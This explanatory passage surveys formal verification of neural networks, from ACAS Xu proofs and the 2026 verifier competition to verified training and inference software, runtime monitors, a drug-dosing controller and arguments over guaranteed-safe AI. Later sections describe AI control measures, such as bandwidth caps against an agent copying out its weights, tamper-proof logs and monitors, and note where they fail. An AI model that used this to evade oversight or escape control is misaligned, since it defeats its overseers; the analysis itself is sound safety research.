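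Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C. If the three parts of a condition have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

*1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),*

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results. With *m* conditions the total can reach *m* only if all of them hold, so anyone who could decide whether the network can output *m* could also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

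The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so the argument needs extra units to exclude values between 0 and 1. The units that Katz and colleagues printed do not exclude any. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021, so the theorem stands. One simple way to close this gap is to require

*x − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) = 0.*

For *x* between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is the distance from *x* to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1.

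NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks that anyone could construct. It does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify.

### Ten days on a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tried their tool, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. An earlier version used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which might not have fitted on certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The output was one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

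Reluplex splits on a ReLU only when it can't make progress otherwise, and it often needed to split on only about a tenth of them. It checked ten properties:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is better than a fixed limit. | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours, without the 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
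| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties). | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right". | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are at very different heights, the advice is never a strong turn. | No answer for 1 network | Not reported |
| If they are at very different heights and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
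| Three other properties required consistent advice in particular regions. | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The total is about ten days, not counting the attempts that ran out of time. General-purpose solvers would have done worse. Katz and colleagues tried five of them on eight much simpler problems, and none solved more than three within four hours. Reluplex solved each of the eight in 93 seconds or less.

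One of the two false properties had a counterexample that confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table. Engineers had also seen this discrepancy in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. They decided that the 35 networks that violated the other property were behaving acceptably, because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. That property was wrong, or at least stricter than necessary, and people had to use their judgement to determine this.

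Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs. For one of them, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 made no difference, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

None of the properties covers whether aircraft that follow the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that they will would also require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

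### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

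Tools have made striking progress on ACAS Xu. The competition tested the same ten properties, the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, often in only a few seconds.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The 94 percent is therefore the share of questions the tool could decide, including those where the network violated the property. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

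| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
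| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of that size, even though these had been deliberately kept shallow and narrow. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer benchmark also left out pictures that a simple method could verify, while some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change.

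Robust networks also tend to be less accurate. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the most accurate network classified 85 percent of small pictures in ten classes correctly, while ordinary networks get more than 95 percent right. For 60 percent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and stayed the same when each brightness value changed by up to two steps. With changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design got 58 percent right, and the tool could prove this stability and correctness for 35 percent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each picture, the tool left about 5 percent of 60,000 questions about such networks undecided.

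### Wrong verdicts

Verification tools are programs too, and the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools in the competition for wrong answers. The winner had one penalised answer, on a benchmark with counterexamples hidden to catch tools that report false proofs. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and Agate 955. These counts overstate the number of false proofs because they include cases in which a tool did not supply a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had written it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

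A tool can report false proofs and avoid a penalty, because the rules penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most of the pictures for which a standard attack could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on this benchmark without penalty, while the overall winner managed 123. Nobody can tell from these results whether ACT proved more than its rivals or reported false proofs, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

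A proof certificate would settle the question. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require one for every claimed proof, but tools did not have to supply one in 2026.

### Language models

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Several other leading developers do not publish the size of their models.

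The largest language model in the research described here is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that small disturbances do not change GPT-2's choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments. At one size of disturbance, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. For this result, the researchers doubled a calculated error margin, because a smaller increase had produced some false certificates. The result is weaker than a strict proof because they chose the factor of two by trial.

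The disturbances also don't correspond to ordinary edits. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and these methods alter those numbers slightly. Replacing "can" with "could" changes the numbers much more.

One benchmark in the competition came closer to real edits. Its designers took questions to chatbots, including medical ones, and used software to generate rewordings with the same meaning. A language model turned each version into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorted the results into two classes. Entrants had to prove or refute that every point in a box around the rewordings belonged to the right class. The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not match any sentence that a person could write. Each proof covers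 only the small network, so it applies to a new rewording only if the language model places that rewording inside the box.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up strict proof but works on much larger networks, because the tester only has to run them. To classify an image, the tester adds random noise to every brightness value, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how stable this majority answer is. If the network answers "pedestrian" on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, the majority answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

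*r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).*

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel brightness.

This holds because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and moving the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the images that the network calls "pedestrian" lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. The share of "pedestrian” answers then falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half if *d* is less than *r*.

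The tester has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that *p* is at least 99.993 percent, which makes *r* about 3.8σ. Doubling that distance with the same σ would take nearly 500 trillion copies, all giving the same answer. More noise also increases the distance but causes the network to make more mistakes.

The certificate for an image therefore has the following form:

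*With 99.9 percent confidence, the majority answer is the same for every image within distance r.*

The remaining 0.1 percent is the chance that an unlucky sample of noise led to a certificate the image should not have received, not the chance that a car will miss a pedestrian. If the majority answer is wrong, the certificate means only that all the nearby images get the same wrong answer. The certificate also covers only the majority answer, not the network on its own, so the car would have to run the network many times for each image.

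Levy and Perl's sampling method assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, whereas smoothing assumes this only of the noise, which the tester chooses.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49 percent of test photographs against changes up to a distance of 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. In a photograph with 150,528 brightness values, one value could change by half its full range, or all of them by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Many real changes, such as a shadow across the road, are much larger.

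### Rounding

Most proofs about networks use exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each step. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

```
h = max(0, x + 16777216)
y = h - 16777216
```

With exact arithmetic, *y* always equals *x*, so one can prove that *y* is at least 0.5 whenever *x* is. On the machine, *x* is lost in the first step, so *y* is always 0. As in Bentley's proof of binary search, the formal model leaves out a limit of the machine.

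Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny. But a tiny error can still change the answer when two scores are almost equal. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this systematically. They searched a trained image classifier for inputs near the edge of what a verifier had accepted, and found images that changed the network's answer although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. They also built networks designed to make a verifier give wrong results.

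The verifier may also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

Rounding also affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

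A tool can allow for the largest possible rounding error at each step and accept a property only if it holds despite that error. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers therefore know how to solve the rounding problem, but the solution makes tools somewhat slower and reduces the number of properties they can prove.

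### What nobody can specify

Better tools would not help prove a property that nobody can write down. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification should be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects.

One could start with:

*For every image x: if x shows a pedestrian, the network answers "pedestrian".*

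As with tumours in X-ray images, nobody can fully define which combinations of brightness values show a pedestrian. The definition would have to include people in wheelchairs, in costume or half hidden behind a van, and if someone could write it as a program, there would be no need to train a network. Good advice is even harder to define, because whether advice is good depends on who asks and what happens afterwards. Seshia and colleagues suspect that a formal specification may be impossible for such tasks.

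Robustness properties avoid the problem by starting from examples. A person labels one image, and the proof extends that label to the images around it. The proof therefore covers only small neighbourhoods around the chosen images. In one benchmark, each property concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which changes the image far less than a pedestrian taking one step. The winner proved 93 of these 100 properties.

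Enlarging the neighbourhood does not remove the difficulty, because a change of size ε may then be large enough to erase a small tumour from an X-ray image. The label should change when the tumour is gone, so a network that keeps the same answer is wrong. The right ε differs from image to image, and choosing it still requires someone who can recognise a tumour.

The environment is also hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues point out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. If engineers allow for every conceivable behaviour of other drivers, the verifier will report many failures that could never happen.

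Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of the network. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write in logic and does not refer to machine learning. This is a sensible way to state what people want, but a proof still has to assume something about what the car detects, as with the sensor on the 737 MAX. Seshia and colleagues want the car to check such assumptions continuously as it drives.

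### Where a full specification exists

Some networks do tasks that people can define completely. This is most common in control, where a network receives a few measurements and physics determines which states are dangerous. One of the competition's benchmarks covers control tasks with two to six measurements. Its properties apply to every state within fixed limits, rather than only to states near a few examples.

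These proofs use a safety certificate, a function V that a network computes from the state *s*. With a suitable choice of sign, the two conditions are:

*If V(s) ≤ 0, then s is safe.*

*If V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the state one step later.*

If the system starts in a state where V is at most 0, the second condition keeps V at most 0 at every later step, and the first ensures that every such state is safe. V works like a loop invariant in a proof about an ordinary program. The winner settled all 12 questions of this kind, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

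The drone in the earlier table is a similar case. The goal is to prove that the controller returns the drone to a stable position from anywhere in a certain region. The benchmark represents the drone's movement with another small network that approximates the equations of flight. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and the real drone may behave differently where the approximation is poor.

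Databases can also use a network to predict where a record is stored in a sorted list. The prediction is good enough if it falls within a fixed distance of the right place. The list gives the right answer for every key, so this requirement can be stated exactly. With a proven limit on the error, the database needs to search only a short stretch of the list. The winner proved all 194 properties in a benchmark that included such networks, some of which had millions of parameters.

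For their February 2026 systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for work published between 2020 and June 2025. From 916 papers, they selected 46 that applied formal methods to machine learning and reported experiments. Some concern proofs about the network itself, while others describe software that monitors the network as it runs or blocks its dangerous actions. The number of papers per year stayed fairly steady, even though the use of AI grew greatly.

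Newcomb and Ochoa found that the methods still struggled with large and complex models and that researchers had rarely tried them in real use. Their review left out work on security and on false statements by language models. They said that language models need new techniques.

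## Proofs about the software around a model

Nobody can define a tumour in pixels, but the job of the code that trains and runs the screening service's network is much easier to specify. The code decodes images, multiplies and adds numbers, and sends each result to the right radiologist. Engineers can verify it as they would any other program, and the 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's study already include image decoders. Training code is harder to verify because its purpose is mathematical and a mistake in it rarely causes a crash.

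### Certigrad

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

If the gradient is wrong, training may simply go badly, and engineers usually blame noisy data or a poor choice of model. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives an example from Theano, a machine-learning library that had been in development for almost a decade. One model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers ran various experiments before they agreed that the library was probably at fault, and they still didn't know the cause.

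Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system, Certigrad, in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it computes gradients correctly. They illustrate the method with a small function called softplus, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ). A test at *x* = 0 gives the right answer, 0.5. But an attempt at a proof ends with this goal:

*For every x: 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).*

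This is false for every *x* except 0, so nobody can prove it. The right-hand side is the correct gradient, so the programmer can also see from the failed proof what to write instead.

Certigrad's own specification is more complicated because it handles networks with random steps. For such a network the loss varies from run to run, and the aim is to reduce its average. The main theorem concerns backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which works backwards from the loss:

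*The average of the computed gradient over all random choices equals the gradient of the average loss.*

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Bias is hard to test for, because a single wrong gradient may look like random variation, and a tester needs many samples to tell the difference.

Selsam and colleagues first wrote a slow, simple version and proved it correct. They started with a program that always returned zero and extended it whenever the proof required more. Then they wrote a faster version that reused stored intermediate results, and tried to prove it equivalent to the first. Although this code was short and simple, they found one conceptual mistake and one syntactic mistake in it while working on the proof.

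The proof also exposed mistakes in the specification. Selsam and colleagues had left out conditions that the theorem requires, such as that every step in the network has a unique name and that certain functions are smooth enough to have a gradient. Because the theorem does not apply to a network that violates any of its conditions, they later wrote a program that tries to prove that a particular network meets them all.

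They saved time by assuming standard mathematics instead of deriving it, which is risky because one false assumption can make anything provable. For example, "*x*/*x* = 1 for every *x*" looks harmless, but in Lean 0/0 is a number like any other, and the rule then leads to

*0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.*

They deliberately made their assumptions slightly too strong in the first draft. Correcting the assumptions added two conditions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

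In a trial on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad reduced the loss as quickly as Google's TensorFlow and took only 7 percent longer per pass through the data. It reached this speed by using Eigen, a matrix arithmetic library that nobody had proved correct. Certigrad's theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while the machine rounds them. Researchers have since modelled 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, so they can state the rounding assumptions explicitly.

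Two mistakes in one small program are too few to show how common such mistakes are in large training systems. Certigrad was also a new program written with a proof in mind, and proving an existing system like TensorFlow correct would be much harder.

The theorem does not cover how well the trained model performs. If radiologists have mislabelled a tenth of the X-ray images, Certigrad will correctly compute gradients that train the model to reproduce those errors. The theorem also does not guarantee that training makes progress. If the true gradient is 1, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1,000 or −998 has the correct average, but half the time it moves the parameter far in the wrong direction.

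### Software that serves a language model

Once a large language model is trained, a server runs it, often answering questions from many customers on the same processor. A mistake in the server could show one customer another's data or let one customer stop the service for everybody. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build such a server with machine-checked proofs. Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are taking part, and ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding it. ARIA wants the teams it funds to use AI heavily in writing the code and proofs, arguing that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

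A specification for keeping customers apart does not have to define a good answer. It might read:

*If customer A sends the same requests in two runs, A receives the same replies in both, whatever customer B sends.*

Even this specification is stricter than it looks, because servers usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums slightly different, which occasionally changes a word in the reply. A server can therefore violate the specification without revealing anything useful about B. The engineers would have to keep the order of the additions the same, which would make the server somewhat slower, or write a weaker specification.

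Other proposals use proofs to limit what an AI system can do with the computers around it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a verified network that caps how much data an AI agent can upload. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so copying it out under a cap of one gigabyte a day would take almost three years. The cap would hold however clever the agent was, provided that every connection went through the verified network. It would not protect a password, which is only a few bytes long.

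The same agenda proposes logs that provably record every event and that nobody can alter afterwards. Investigators could rely on such a log after a malfunction, though it would not prevent one. The agenda also proposes strict boundaries between agents that share a machine. These would require a verified compiler or language runtime, because a runtime can itself contain bugs, such as the overflow in Lean's.

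RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a report from August 2026, applies similar ideas to an entire building, mainly to prevent hostile states from stealing trained models. The design divides the computers into separate zones, uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and has formally verified rules for communication between zones. As a result, connectivity is limited and operators cannot readily change the software. These restrictions make sense for a proof, because a small program that never changes is the easiest kind to verify, but they would be hard to accept for a commercial service that updates its software every week.

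These are all plans and designs, so they show which properties people want to prove. Finding out how well the resulting systems work will require building and attacking them.

### Guarding a component that nobody can verify

If engineers cannot prove that a network behaves safely, they can put a simpler program, called a monitor, between the network and the outside world. The monitor checks each action the network proposes against a rule, and if the action breaks the rule, the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safe one. Engineers then need to prove the correctness of only the monitor and the connections that prevent the network from bypassing it. The network and monitor work like channels A and B of a reactor's protection system.

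Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this arrangement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They define assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as one in a million demands. For the most critical systems, the bound is typically below one in a billion, which is too low to establish by testing. The remaining evidence has to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and what prevents it.

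Developers lack this understanding of a trained network because they produce its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that keeping faults out of the network cannot be the main way to make an AI system dependable. They prefer to assume that the network will make mistakes and to build a system that tolerates them. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin much the same way.

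Bloomfield and Rushby's argument goes slightly too far in tying assurance to understanding. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks although nobody could explain what each parameter did. A proof can therefore replace some of the missing understanding when the network is small and has a precise specification. A network that recognises pedestrians meets neither condition, so Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion seems right for such networks. They call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

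### The danger condition and the sensors

To recognise danger, a monitor needs a rule that a program can check. Suppose a car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary object and can slow down by *a* metres per second every second. A simple monitor brakes as soon as

*distance ≤ v²/(2a).*

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, with *a* = 8, this means braking 25 metres before the object. If we ignore the delay before the brakes act, we could prove in a few lines that the car always stops in time.

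But the proof assumes that the distance reading and the figure for tyre grip are correct. If either is wrong, the car can hit the object even though the monitor applies its rule correctly. When the sensor overstates the distance by five metres, the car is still moving at about 32 km/h when it reaches the object. On a wet road with half the grip, it arrives at about 51 km/h even if the sensor is perfect.

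The car must also notice that an object is there. This usually requires a neural network, and a monitor that relies on the same network will fail along with it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for self-driving cars are hard to build without AI for perception. They suggest layers of protection, in which a guard that uses some AI has a simpler or different guard of its own, down to a final layer of conventional software. They also suggest using different kinds of sensors and dividing the operating conditions into narrow cases. These measures reduce reliance on any one network, but people still have to run tests to estimate how often all of the networks fail together.

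A monitor for a chatbot's advice would not even have a rule that defines good advice. It could check that a suggested dose is below the maximum on the packet, but not that the patient has described the symptoms correctly or needs the drug.

### A controller for an antibiotic

Drug dosing has both a quantity to limit, the drug's concentration in the blood, and equations that predict how it changes. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used a neural network controller to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may fail to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* cites a study in which 31.7 percent of patients suffered kidney damage from the drug. The researchers aimed to prove that the controller never pushes the concentration above a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

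The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated records of 50 patients, in which a simple set of rules had chosen the doses.

They model the body as a single container of volume V. The body absorbs the drug at a rate *k*a and removes it at a rate *k*e. After a dose D by mouth, the concentration at time *t* is

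*C(D, t) = D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t)).*

It rises to a peak and then falls. With the made-up but plausible values V = 50 litres, *k*a = 1 per hour and *k*e = 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after 2.6 hours and is 0.774 × D/V.

The property that the network must satisfy is:

*For every concentration c up to the limit: c + the peak from the new dose ≤ the limit.*

Suppose the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 30. The new dose may then add at most 10, so the network may give no more than about 646 milligrams.

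This property concerns only one dose, and Marabou, a solver for neural networks, can check it. The rest of the argument is a proof in Rocq that works like a loop invariant. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, all the earlier doses are wearing off when the patient takes the next one. The total can therefore never exceed *c* plus the new peak, which is within the limit. When the following dose is due, the concentration is still within the limit, so the same argument applies. Solvers for neural networks usually cannot prove anything about an unlimited number of doses, because they analyse the network but not the patient.

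A specification language called Vehicle produces both the query for Marabou and the corresponding assumption in Rocq. This makes it less likely that the two tools use different versions of the property, though Vehicle could have a bug.

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The network's dose leaves enough room below the limit. | Marabou checks this for given values of V, *k*a and *k*e. Rocq accepts the result without a proof certificate. |
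| If every dose leaves enough room, the total stays below the limit. | Proved in Rocq for any number of doses |
| The body behaves like a single container and the patient takes the drug by mouth. | Assumed |
| V, *k*a and *k*e are right for this patient and do not change. | Assumed |
| The controller knows the concentration before each dose. | Assumed |
| The patient stays within the ranges for the network's inputs, such as 50 to 100 kilograms and 36.5 to 40 °C. | Assumed |
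| The device gives nothing when the network chooses a dose below a tiny threshold. | Assumed, because Marabou could not check the exact limit |

The assumption that the drug is taken by mouth matters most. Hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. With the example values, the proved property would allow a dose of 2,583 milligrams for a patient with no drug in the blood. Given through a one-hour drip, that dose would raise the concentration to about 49 milligrams per litre, above the limit of 40. Sirman and colleagues say that their method applies to any drug taken by mouth, which describes their proof more accurately than calling it a proof about vancomycin.

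The assumption of constant rates is also weak for this drug. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood, so if they deteriorate during treatment, *k*e falls and the original check no longer applies. A wrong blood test could be dangerous too. If the laboratory reports 20 milligrams per litre when the true value is 30, the largest permitted dose would raise the patient's level to about 44.

The theorem itself also has a gap, because its formula for the total concentration adds up the controller's doses but leaves out any drug that was in the blood at the start. Suppose a patient starts at 30 and receives the largest permitted dose. After 12 hours the true concentration is about 13.4, but the formula gives only 4.3. A controller that relied on this figure could give a second dose that takes the patient to about 46. A controller that used a correct blood test would not make this mistake, and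 adding the initial drug to the formula would probably repair the proof.

Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. The properties they proved set no useful minimum dose, so a network that always chose a dose just above zero would satisfy them all and leave the patient untreated.

A monitor could provide the same protection with much less work. In the proof, the network is an arbitrary function that satisfies the property, so one can add a line of ordinary code that reduces any excessive dose to

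*(limit − c) × V / 0.775,*

with the peak factor rounded up to be safe. The theorem would then apply to any network that never chooses a negative dose, including one far too large for Marabou. Verifying the network still has an advantage, because its doses never need correcting and the device needs no extra part. But the monitor and the verified network depend on the same blood test and the same model of the patient, so neither protects against a mistake in those.

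Other medical devices could divide the work in the same way. Sirman and colleagues mention devices that deliver drugs to control blood pressure. They would also like to replace the simulated prescribing rules with a controller trained for the best patient outcomes. Such a controller would probably be less predictable than one that imitates simple rules, so a fixed limit on the dose would be more useful.

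### Correct software and bad answers

For the screening service, proofs about the surrounding software could rule out several serious malfunctions:

| Malfunction | What engineers would prove | What they would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged image file crashes the server. | The program exits normally for every file up to a given size. | The processor and operating system match their formal models. |
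| One woman's result appears under another's name. | Each result depends only on the image with the same patient number. | The clinic attached the right number to the image. |
| An arithmetic routine returns the wrong sum. | The result is within a stated distance of the exact sum. | The hardware works. |
| The X-ray machine delivers too much radiation. | The machine stops when the measured dose reaches the limit. | The radiation meter is accurate. |

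All four properties can hold while the network misses a tumour. A verified chatbot server would deliver dangerous medical advice exactly as the model produced it. Proofs about the software still make such cases easier to investigate, because engineers can look for the cause in the model or its data without first having to rule out arithmetic errors.

People can also use a correct result badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe failures in which every component meets its requirements but the combination does harm, and they blame many of these on engineers who draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite a hazard analysis of an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs. The analysis included the people and organisations around the system, and it found hazards nobody had recognised. At the screening service, a radiologist who has seen the network give the right answer a thousand times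 may stop looking closely at the images it marks as clear.

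## Arguments over near-zero risk from AI

A proof that a server isolates its customers from one another, or that a device never exceeds a safe dose, rules out one kind of malfunction. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proof to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people. They call this the only path that guarantees safety, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They say its owner could be sure that it "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

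*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes a more careful claim, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. It argues that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Near the top of its scale of guarantees, a proof shows that the probability of failure is 0 "relative to the world model", a mathematical description of the world that may differ from the real one.

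According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, the two most substantive critiques are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson wrote that most advocates expect proofs to effectively guarantee a 0 percent failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe called this unfair, because the 2024 proposal does not depend on a 0 percent rate and a specification can allow some probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about that proposal, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro fairly well.

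### The argument from impossibility

Tegmark and Omohundro would let neural networks discover knowledge and methods, and then have AI rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. They do not expect to verify language models directly, because they consider the models' inner workings too messy. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would check for a valid proof before acting, and a global standard would require manufacturers to build them that way.

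Advocates of provably safe AI base part of their case on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find that way. For a computer, this follows without the theorem, because a computer has a finite number of states. A search through all of them would either reach a forbidden state or finish without reaching one, and in the second case the record of the search would prove that the property holds.

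This argument shows that a proof exists, but not that anyone could find it or write it down, since even one kilobyte of memory has too many states to list. The argument also concerns a formal model of the computer rather than the physical machine, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to counter such attacks with devices that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. Ideally, they want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They list this among the unsolved problems, so the hardware meant to make unsafe actions impossible still lacks the guarantee it needs.

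### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that anyone can check, ideally a proof certificate, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the work on the antibiotic controller, the equations for the drug's concentration were the world model, the upper limit was the specification, and Marabou and Rocq together were the verifier.

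Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that someone has proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | People judge the results by intuition. | Experts write comprehensive safety properties in logic. |
| Verifier | Engineers run whatever tests occur to them. | A proof puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. |

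To get from a proof to a statement about the real world, one also needs to know how far to trust the world model. Suppose the system acts in *n* steps, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. If a proof shows that the system always meets the specification in the model, then

*P(the system meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.*

If the proof instead allows a small probability δ of failure in the model, the two risks add up to at most

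*P(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.*

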